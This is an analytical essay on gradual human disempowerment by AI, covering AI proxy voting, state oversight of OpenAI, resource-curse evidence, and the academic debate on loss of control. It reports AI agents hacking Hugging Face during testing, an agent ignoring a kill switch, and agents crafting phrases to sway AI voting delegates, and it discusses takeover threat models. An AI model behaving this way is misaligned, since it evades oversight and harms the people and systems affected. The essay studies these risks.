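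Institutions vote more, but the savers whose money they invest usually have no say in those votes. An index fund's manager votes the fund's shares, and only 8 per cent of BlackRock's funds let investors cast their own votes, according to Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. Many managers have relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC's director of investment management, blames this partly on regulation, saying that fund managers came to believe they had to vote on everything and that buying advice was the cheapest way to do so. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, gained influence over thousands of companies without needing to own shares in them. Together they control more than 90 per cent of the market, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory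 Firms Under Siege* (2026).

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business replaced those advisers with AI for its votes at American companies, according to a company memo cited in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. The platform, Proxy IQ, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). So people at the bank keep the formal authority to decide. But if each meeting had ten questions and each question took ten minutes to consider properly, they would need 5,000 hours a year, and it would be natural for them to accept most of the platform's recommendations.

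Torrenzano suspects that JPMorgan has made itself the new gatekeeper. JPMorgan does at least owe duties to the clients whose money it manages, and if other managers build their own systems, two advisers will shape fewer votes. But a saver in one of these funds has no more say than before. If the companies she owns were fully automated, AI would write the proposals and recommend how to vote on them, and many of the remaining votes would go to the board under a standing instruction.

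Some companies avoid the problem of scattered owners by giving certain shares extra votes. If a founder has 100 million shares with ten votes each and the public has 900 million with one vote each, the founder owns 10 per cent of the company and casts 53 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such shares. An owner like that has the power and the motive to study an AI-run company closely, so the vote remains a real means of control, but only for that one person, whom the nurse could never outvote.

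Ordinary shareholders haven't entirely given up trying to influence companies. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026, the highest in recent years, while the number of proposals fell.

### An AI delegate for every shareholder

AI might also make voting worthwhile for the nurse. If she held shares in 500 companies and each put ten questions to a vote every year, spending five minutes on each question would take her more than 400 hours a year. An AI delegate could read every document overnight. She could tell it once that she cares about road safety and dislikes large bonuses, and it could vote on that basis at all 500 meetings. McRitchie wants standing instructions roughly like these, based on investors' own priorities.

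At the logistics company, individuals own 40 per cent of the shares but now cast about a fifth of the votes. If delegates voted all of those shares, they would account for 46 per cent of the votes. Delegates could also find other owners who wanted the same thing and propose a candidate with them. Software could cheaply do much of the canvassing that was so expensive for Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana.

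Much of this power could go to the delegates' suppliers, because most people don't change default settings. If four-fifths of the individual shareholders used one company's delegate and kept its defaults, that company would in effect cast 37 per cent of the votes without owning any shares. It would then hold the position that proxy advisers hold now. JPMorgan's platform at least serves a firm that invests its clients' money, whereas a delegate's supplier might also be selling AI agents to the company whose shareholders are voting.

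Delegates can also be misled by other AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) is about systems in which the principal is itself an AI agent that assigns tasks to others. A delegate that depended on summaries from the logistics company's agents would be in a similar position to that principal. The company's agents could also learn which phrases persuade delegates and use them in every proposal.

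A shareholder could guard against some of this by choosing a delegate from a supplier with no ties to the company and occasionally asking it to explain a vote. Regulators would also have to help. Hunter reports that SEC guidance from October 2026 allows voting programmes in which shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, with certain caveats, but companies need only offer a standing instruction to vote with the board.

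Even a perfect delegate could only help the nurse elect directors who promise to stop using unsafe carriers, and couldn't make the company's agents stop using them.

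## Could governments keep or restore human control?

A government can, without a shareholder vote, order the logistics company to stop using its unsafe carriers. If the company keeps using them, the government can fine it, suspend its licence or close it. These powers lie outside the company, so they would remain even if the directors and shareholders had lost every control point inside it. But officials would have to find out what the company was doing and want to stop it.

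### What a state can do to a company

| Power | Example | Difficulty with a fully automated firm |
|---|---|---|
| License | American freight brokers must register with a federal agency | The agents may change after officials approve them |
| Inspect | Bank examiners read a bank's internal records | The agents may have written the records |
| Tax | Most governments tax company profits | The company pays and keeps the same aims |
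| Suspend | Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 | Customers may have no substitute |
| Take over | American regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 | The new managers need working access to the agents |
| Break up | AT&T split up in 1984, ten years after the government sued | It is slow, and more competitors may mean more pressure to drop checks |
| Dissolve | Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abuse | Services stop, and copies of the agents can work for another company |

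Dissolving the logistics company would stop its unsafe bookings, but it would also stop every other delivery. A takeover avoids that problem. For example, on Friday 10 March 2023, Californian regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. By Monday the bank had a new chief executive and customers could withdraw their money. The FDIC needed the old staff to keep the bank running, so it offered them 45 days' employment at one and a half times their pay.

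An official who took over the logistics company wouldn't have to persuade anyone to stay, but would need the administrator password, just as the directors would after dismissing their chief executive. A regulator could make emergency access a condition of the company's licence and test that access every year.

Suspending an AI also requires a working off switch. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond when a "kill switch" was activated. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered research into such switches, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

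### What OpenAI promised two states

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California gained some control over OpenAI from outside the company. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, so in this case Kathy Jennings, who held that office, represented all of humanity.

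OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of its business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to put the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

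The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI adds some ways to check on OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's control or mission, and Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the change. A San Francisco court decides disputes about the agreement.

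Neither attorney general has a vote or a veto. They get information and advance notice, but they have to go to court to stop a decision. The nonprofit's directors may also give up the special shares that let them appoint the corporation's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

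### How the states have used their powers

The agreement required the nonprofit to add a director who served on no other OpenAI board. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who had argued with Andrew Critch about the production web. His appointment brought the number of such directors to two out of 11, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy coalition's review of the agreement's first year. The other nine also sit on the corporation's board, so they are supposed to check a company they also run, which is a weak arrangement even if all nine are honest. In May the coalition EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

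The safety committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test. The committee also oversees safety during development, including tests, but a few part-time directors can't watch every one. The attorneys general couldn't have learned of the attack in time from quarterly meetings either, since OpenAI itself was slow to trace it to its agents.

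Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served its own subpoena. Jennings had said a year earlier that she was "not shy" about suing, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*.

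California sued first, on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), Bonta's office accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and said the company had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta.

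California wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta counts 80 known incidents. If the court treated each as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, so the order would matter far more than the penalties.

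California could have brought these claims against any business, with or without the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI still wanted their approval, and they used it to keep the nonprofit in charge. After they gave it, they had to rely on subpoenas and lawsuits again. A licence that expired every two years would restore that leverage at each renewal.

Other states have tried to stop some of OpenAI's work directly. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company on 3 August, asking it to pause only the tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to bar work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware.

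Alabama then demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, although the August letter had asked the company to protect whistleblowers. Employees who expect a state government to learn their names may decide not to raise concerns, so the demand could weaken one of the human checks a company still has.

### Why would a state act for its citizens?

A state can evidently profit from an AI company and still take it to court, as California did when it sued OpenAI. California's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. According to the 2025 agreement, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in economic benefits.

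But money also gives the AI industry ways to resist government control. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware's attorney general. Delaware legislator Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that he sees the Artificial Intelligence Company proposal as a way to bring in more company fees.

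Kulveit and colleagues think AI poses a more basic danger than lobbying, because it would make states less dependent on people's work, taxes and military service, and this dependence gives states a reason to serve their citizens. A government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, citizens could still have the vote, but governments could lose most of their other reasons to listen to them.

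Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. If an unpopular law led people to work and spend 10 per cent less, the state would lose $8 billion. If AI companies paid $90 billion of the total and people paid only $10 billion, the same reaction would cost the state $1 billion.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea the "intelligence curse", in a 2025 essay series of that name. They compare AI to oil, which lets rulers neglect schools and courts because their income doesn't depend on productive citizens. Once AI does the work, Drago and Laine argue, governments and companies will likewise get a better return from investing in AI than in people. They think people could avoid this with AI that makes workers more valuable, technology that reduces the need to centralise power to guard against AI's dangers, and stronger democratic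 institutions.

Usefulness may not matter so much. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, because pensioners vote and because their children want them looked after. States also don't always treat the people they need well. Agustina Paglayan, whose research Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

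But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work the economy didn't need. The closest evidence comes from states that get most of their revenue from oil and minerals.

### What resource revenue does to governments

Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy because of its oil. That is a substantial difference, but oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and his comparison could not rule out all of those differences as the cause.

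Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to deal with this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over long periods, some from 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. In some tests, the countries became more democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took over the industry from foreign companies and began to collect most of the income. This fits the theory fairly well, since oil could hardly free a government from relying on taxes while the profits went abroad. The effect across countries therefore seems real for recent decades, but it depends on who gets the money.

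Taxing people can lead them to demand more from their government. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property tax campaign in a Congolese city, where officials collected the tax in a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighbourhoods. In the taxed neighbourhoods, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points (31 per cent) more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. The experiment did not measure whether officials served them better.

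Luis Martínez found in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023) that schools, health care and water supply in Colombian towns improved more when the towns raised extra money from property taxes than when they received the same amount in oil royalties.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. It saves most of the revenue in a public fund and limits how much the government may spend from it each year. Botswana has held elections since independence in 1966 despite its dependence on diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. In Kuwait, by contrast, citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but they could do little when the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

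Today's rich democracies resemble Norway more than Kuwait, because they will have elections, courts and a free press before AI provides most of their revenue, as Norway did before it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army and to pay high taxes on their wages. Its experience therefore shows that democratic institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they can survive when citizens have no economic role.

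The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because a state with AI soldiers, police and officials would need fewer people than any oil state ever has. An oil state still needs people to guard the pipelines, and it may have to bargain with its taxpayers when the price of oil collapses.

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because it goes to companies first. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can at least threaten to move to another country, which may leave a government depending on the company's goodwill. The evidence suggests that governments that stop depending on taxpayers tend to become less responsive, and that institutions that already work can prevent much of the damage. But none of this evidence covers a state that no longer needs its people at all.

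### Human approval

Governments could try to keep people in charge before that point, most simply by requiring a human to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

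The list of high-risk uses mainly protects people whom AI judges, such as job applicants and borrowers, and wasn't written to keep owners in control of companies. Choosing a freight carrier, for example, probably isn't on it. Because a fully automated firm hires nobody, the rules on hiring wouldn't apply to it either.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that most people can't provide the oversight they require. People tend to defer to the software, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to show that its use of an algorithm is justified, and that the proposed oversight works, before it uses the system.

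*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that formal channels for objecting can make AI decisions look legitimate even if almost no objection succeeds. That warning is useful, but the paper doesn't establish its main claim, that governments will irreversibly lose the human capacity to challenge AI. Its model multiplies this capacity each year by a number that can't exceed one, so it assumes from the start that lost capacity can never recover, whatever anybody does.

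Green's criticism applies fully to a rule that a person must approve each of the logistics company's 100,000 daily decisions, since the rule would only add a signature to each one. But a rule could instead require a person to check each new carrier against the government's own safety records and approve it before its first load. If the company took on ten carriers a day and each check took 20 minutes, one person could finish in under three and a half hours and could reject unsafe carriers. An approval rule can work if it covers few enough decisions, if the approver has evidence the agents didn't write, and if the company's software blocks bookings with unapproved carriers.

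### Audits and board committees

Outside auditors address a different failure, in which the people in charge can't see what the agents do. Illinois's SB 315 provides for external audits of AI developers. The accord that President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies in September 2026 also includes an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, so courts can't enforce it.

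An auditor also needs a reason to tell the truth. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experiment, some plants were instead assigned an auditor at random, who was paid from a central fund and had some readings checked by other inspectors. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

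The plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Likewise, an audit of the logistics company would have little effect if its directors could ignore the report, and much more if a bad result suspended the company's licence to take on new carriers.

A board committee can have that kind of power without government action, as OpenAI's safety committee does on paper. Its members can change the outcome if they can block an action and have their own staff to investigate. OpenAI's committee can block actions, but the *OpenAI Report Card* relays doubts about whether it has its own staff.

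### Taxes and limits on ownership

Taxes on AI revenue address lost income but don't restore human control. The logistics company could pay half its profit in tax and still use any carriers it chose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using such taxes to support people and subsidise human participation in important industries, which might preserve some human checks. But they warn that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it, since the state can threaten to stop paying.

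Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022. The state's highest court ruled that he could, because the dividend depended on the annual budget. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but most dividends since then have still been smaller than the old formula would give. A constitutional right to the dividend would make it harder to cut, but only if the government were willing to obey the constitution.

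Limits on what AI systems can own would stop them from building up wealth that no living person controls. A law could require a human at the end of every chain of ownership and forbid trusts that bind their trustees to follow an AI system's instructions. These rules would not guarantee human control, because the human owner might be somebody paid to sign. Governments would also have to know who owns what, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a law that required them to report their real owners.

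Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions like these to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and a country that gives up much of AI's benefit may fall behind one that doesn't. This argument is weaker against rules that cost little. Requiring a twenty-minute check of each new carrier would hardly make a company or a country uncompetitive, but requiring human dispatchers might.

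### Measuring human influence

A government would need to notice that people were losing control before it could respond. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

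These figures would be useful warnings, but they wouldn't show whether a person could still change a decision. If the logistics company's directors rejected only one proposal in a thousand, the agents might be excellent, or the directors might have stopped reading the proposals. A regulator could learn more from an unannounced drill. It could ask the board to drop one carrier and replace one group of agents, and time how long the company took. Inspectors could then check at the loading dock whether the carrier's trucks had stopped coming.

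## If some humans keep control, is humanity still disempowered?

Passing such a drill would show that six people control the logistics company. If every large company worked the same way, a few hundred people could control most of the economy while more than eight billion others had hardly any say in it.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a few humans would stay in charge or nobody would. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans in general would lose their influence. Many of their critics think that some humans would keep it, and that the danger is that there would be so few of them.

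### The argument in six claims

The case for gradual disempowerment runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them both by steering them deliberately and through implicit alignment, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
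4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events. They may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

None of these claims requires an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone.

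The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If AI does that work, her wages stop, and she needs some other income to buy the coffee.

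People also use their work and money to put pressure on companies. They strike, boycott products, avoid jobs in industries they dislike and donate to causes. Human dispatchers could strike over the logistics company's unsafe carriers. If AIs did the dispatching, the company would have no human dispatchers to bargain with, and a boycott by people with little money wouldn't cost it much.

The lost wages have to go to someone, though. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year, of which $600 goes to workers and $400 to owners of capital. The poorer nine-tenths of households earn $400 of the wages and own a quarter of the capital, so they receive $500, or half of the total. AI then takes over all the work and makes the economy ten times larger. All income now goes to owners, so these households, which still own a quarter of the capital, receive $2,500. They are five times richer, but their share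 has fallen from a half to a quarter, while the richest tenth's has risen from a half to three-quarters. Full automation alone therefore moves influence from workers to owners. AI systems gain influence only if the owners also lose control of what they own.

Workers may see little reason to resist until it is too late. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the transition with a simplified model in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. In that case, workers would be doing well during the years when a strike could still hurt their employers. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer could take the work back later.

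### What working control points would change

If the people in charge of companies had meaningful control, an important step in the argument would fail, because human work could disappear from a company without deliberate human control disappearing too. Directors who could see what their AI agents were doing, and stop it, could also refuse to pursue a harmful reward, at least where competition allowed it.

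But working control points wouldn't give workers back the power to strike, and they wouldn't stop harm from spreading between companies, governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. The industry's boards had no difficulty controlling their companies. The logistics company's directors could likewise have their agents lobby effectively against the road-safety regulator.

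Using one system to correct another can move the problem from the first to the second. For instance, a government could protect citizens from manipulative AI-made media by deciding what may circulate, but it would then have much more power over how they understood the world, including the government itself.

Culture could also change what people want from companies. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it. AI systems that can spread ideas by themselves would remove that limit. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is sceptical about much of the argument, praises this point. Directors could keep full control of a company and still use it to pursue goals they had picked up from AI companions and AI-written news.

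### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps much better off than today, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Fast growth might hide the change. Eventually almost all economic activity could consist of building computers and running calculations that no human understands or wants. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer use its resources for its own ends.

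In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Suppose a family's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, but the cost of its housing, food and energy rises tenfold, from $12,000 to $120,000. The family couldn't afford these necessities even if films and games cost almost nothing.

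This second outcome is hard to reach if anyone with a lot of wealth wants to prevent it. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, it would take 1 per cent of output to give everyone today's standard of living. If everything people needed became ten times more expensive, it would take 10 per cent. A few hundred people who controlled most of the economy could easily afford that. So absolute disempowerment would probably happen only if the people in control didn't care about everyone else, or if no people were in control.

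Much less has to go wrong for relative disempowerment to occur. In the $1,000 economy example, most households lost half their share of income even though owners kept control of every company.

### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three of the losses that "disempowerment" can refer to. The paper is about AI systems that seize power. Applying its terms to a few hundred human owners extends its argument, but helps show what those owners' control would and wouldn't preserve.

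Domination is illegitimate power over others, where power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the team without dominating it, because the players have agreed to the training, benefit from it and can leave. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible sign is that its holder could use it against people's interests. On that test, the few hundred owners would dominate almost everyone, at least potentially. If they ran every freight company, they could stop deliveries to a town whose newspaper had criticised them, and the town would have no other supplier.

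It is harder to say whether the owners would use this power. Bales argues that AI systems would have a reason to control people only while they needed human labour or feared human interference. Very capable systems might have little use for people and little to fear from them. The argument applies fairly well to owners with AI staff too. They wouldn't need to force anyone to work, but they might still fear protests and elections. Once they no longer feared those, they would have less reason either to oppress people or to look after them.

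Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. For Bales, whether AI systems would incapacitate people depends largely on how ambitious the systems' goals are. A system with a modest goal needs modest resources, but one whose goal covers vast distances and long periods could always use more. Human owners differ in the same way. An owner who wants a large house and a yacht will leave plenty for others, but one who wants to settle other planets or stay ahead of the other owners may not.

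Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans as a species lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. He explicitly excludes rule by a few people, because even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" count as human influence. If 300 people decided the future, humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense, although only about one person in 27 million would have a say.

So if a few hundred owners kept control, most people would be exposed to domination and might or might not be able to live well, but humans would still decide humanity's future. Someone who cares mainly about human control of the future could find this outcome tolerable, but people outside the group would take little comfort in being ignored by humans rather than by AI.

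### Would power go to a few people or to none?

Critics of the argument often accept that institutions serve people partly because they need people, but doubt that AI would end up with the power people lost. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the versions of the argument that seem convincing either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans.

One critic expects AI systems to be honest enough not to tell flagrant lies to the people they work for. The critic also expects that no powerful society will give AI systems strong property rights before it trusts their values, and that no war will break out that could destroy humanity. Under these conditions, owners and politicians would know roughly what companies were doing and could change it. For example, if companies built gold statues of AI while people starved, a candidate who promised to stop them would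 presumably do well.

This critic concedes that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost, but asks for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and nobody benefits. The story would have to end with AI systems pursuing values that no human holds, rather than with rich shareholders or a dictator in control.

One of the paper's authors replied that trouble could come even if the conditions mostly held, because an executive who stops a harmful practice changes little if every competitor continues it. That is a reason to worry, but it isn't the story the critic wanted. Such a story might start with a trust bound to follow an AI system's instructions. But humanity would lose control this way only if most large owners set up such trusts and governments left them alone.

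Another critic takes up Christiano's and Kosoy's objection to the production web and doubts that the threat would exist if developers could make AI systems intent-aligned at little extra cost. The critic expects the people in charge to ask their AI for advice and refuse any arrangement that would take away their power. Some humans would then stay in control, even if they were purely selfish and didn't cooperate with rivals.

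One author points out that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their organisations require, and an AI aligned with a company's growth might keep pursuing growth after that growth had stopped helping anyone. Another participant in the debate doubts that people would take good advice. Hugo Chávez, for example, imposed price controls on Venezuela even though he could have consulted the world's best economists.

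A defender of the argument also offered a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction, but requires that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicts that team A will survive, but that its humans will no longer be in charge.

The critic answered that B's AI could compete in the same way and let its humans decide what to do with the winnings. B would then win almost half the time. If nobody had solved alignment, B would do worse, because it would have to pause to work on it. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and a one-month pause gives B a 50 per cent chance of making its AI safe. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 1/3. Its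 chance of winning with a safe AI is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

That is a third of B's initial chance. But the critic calls this a failure to align AI, made worse by a rival that didn't care, and doesn't consider it gradual.

The two sides disagree most about whether keeping humans in control slows a company down once or permanently. A company can survive being a month behind its competitors. But if human control makes it grow more slowly every year, it falls further behind, as in the race that leads to Critch's production web. Even an aligned AI might repeatedly present its owners with a choice between keeping control and staying competitive. For example, it could offer to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If the owners accepted seven such offers, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be about 48 per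 cent (0.9⁷).

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* is even stronger than the paper claims. He thinks it leaves out the premise that AI systems will increasingly act without their owners' direct control, because owners who allow this will outcompete those who don't. He also thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misread the paper by assuming that humans would own every AI system and therefore control it.

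If the control points work, much of Mowshowitz's premise would be wrong. An owner can let agents make 100,000 decisions a day and still be able to replace them. Mowshowitz expects many people to deliberately free AI systems, but the law doesn't yet let a freed system own anything in its own name. So his premise is more convincing about who makes daily decisions than about who can overturn them.

On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case if AI systems are intent-aligned and the people in charge can see what the systems do. Those are big assumptions, and companies might fail to meet them long before anyone noticed. Even if both conditions hold, the critics' answer is reassuring mainly for people who own a lot.

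One of the paper's authors also argues that gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely, much as races between companies do. At the logistics company, for example, an AI system seeking power would have far less left to seize if people had already given it the trucks, the bank accounts and the records. So even someone who worries only about misaligned AI has reason to care whether ordinary companies keep their control points.

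Researchers haven't settled how important power grabs are relative to gradual disempowerment. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post about work by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this among the things its author wishes people understood better.

### Would people let it happen?

Both sides of this debate mostly discuss incentives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out what people do when they see a threat coming. He calls these scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main force and society as the thing it acts on. They include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but not feedback that could slow it down, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

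Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some users to grow attached to it while others rebel. Beliefs about AI could matter as much as the technology, just as a sound bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

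Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support, as state governments investigated and sued OpenAI over agents that were far from running an economy. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that whoever stays outside loses to whoever goes in. They discuss regulation, protest and revolution, and they think people can still intervene, but they claim that resistance loses its force as AI replaces workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If an unsafe truck killed a child next year, angry dispatchers and voters might force the company to change its carriers. The same anger might achieve nothing twenty years later, when the company had no human dispatchers and the government no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

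Conflict could also make matters worse. Jedlička himself describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, helped draw more government money into military science. Fear of a rival country's AI might similarly speed up automation. His critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would follow a single smooth path, but it doesn't show that bad outcomes are unlikely.

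### Is sharing control with AI always a loss?

Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, but he notes that the answer depends on who loses power. A cruel dictator losing control of a country is different from a democracy losing it, and people the dictator was starving might reasonably prefer a careful AI system.

Bales also imagines a future in which humans keep Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation did, but people could still build a flourishing society. Bales isn't sure that "disempowerment" is the right word for this. He thinks that depends partly on whether the AI systems' own civilisation would be morally desirable. If the systems had moral status and vastly outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have most of the influence, though that wouldn't mean people should create them.

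Mowshowitz accepts that a future under AI control needn't be a disaster, but he thinks a good outcome is especially unlikely if humans lose control by accident. A single shareholder can lose control by accident too. When she lets an AI delegate cast her votes, she is sharing control as long as she can take them back. If she discovers ten years later that she can't, she has lost control, even if the delegate has voted well.

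### Four possible outcomes

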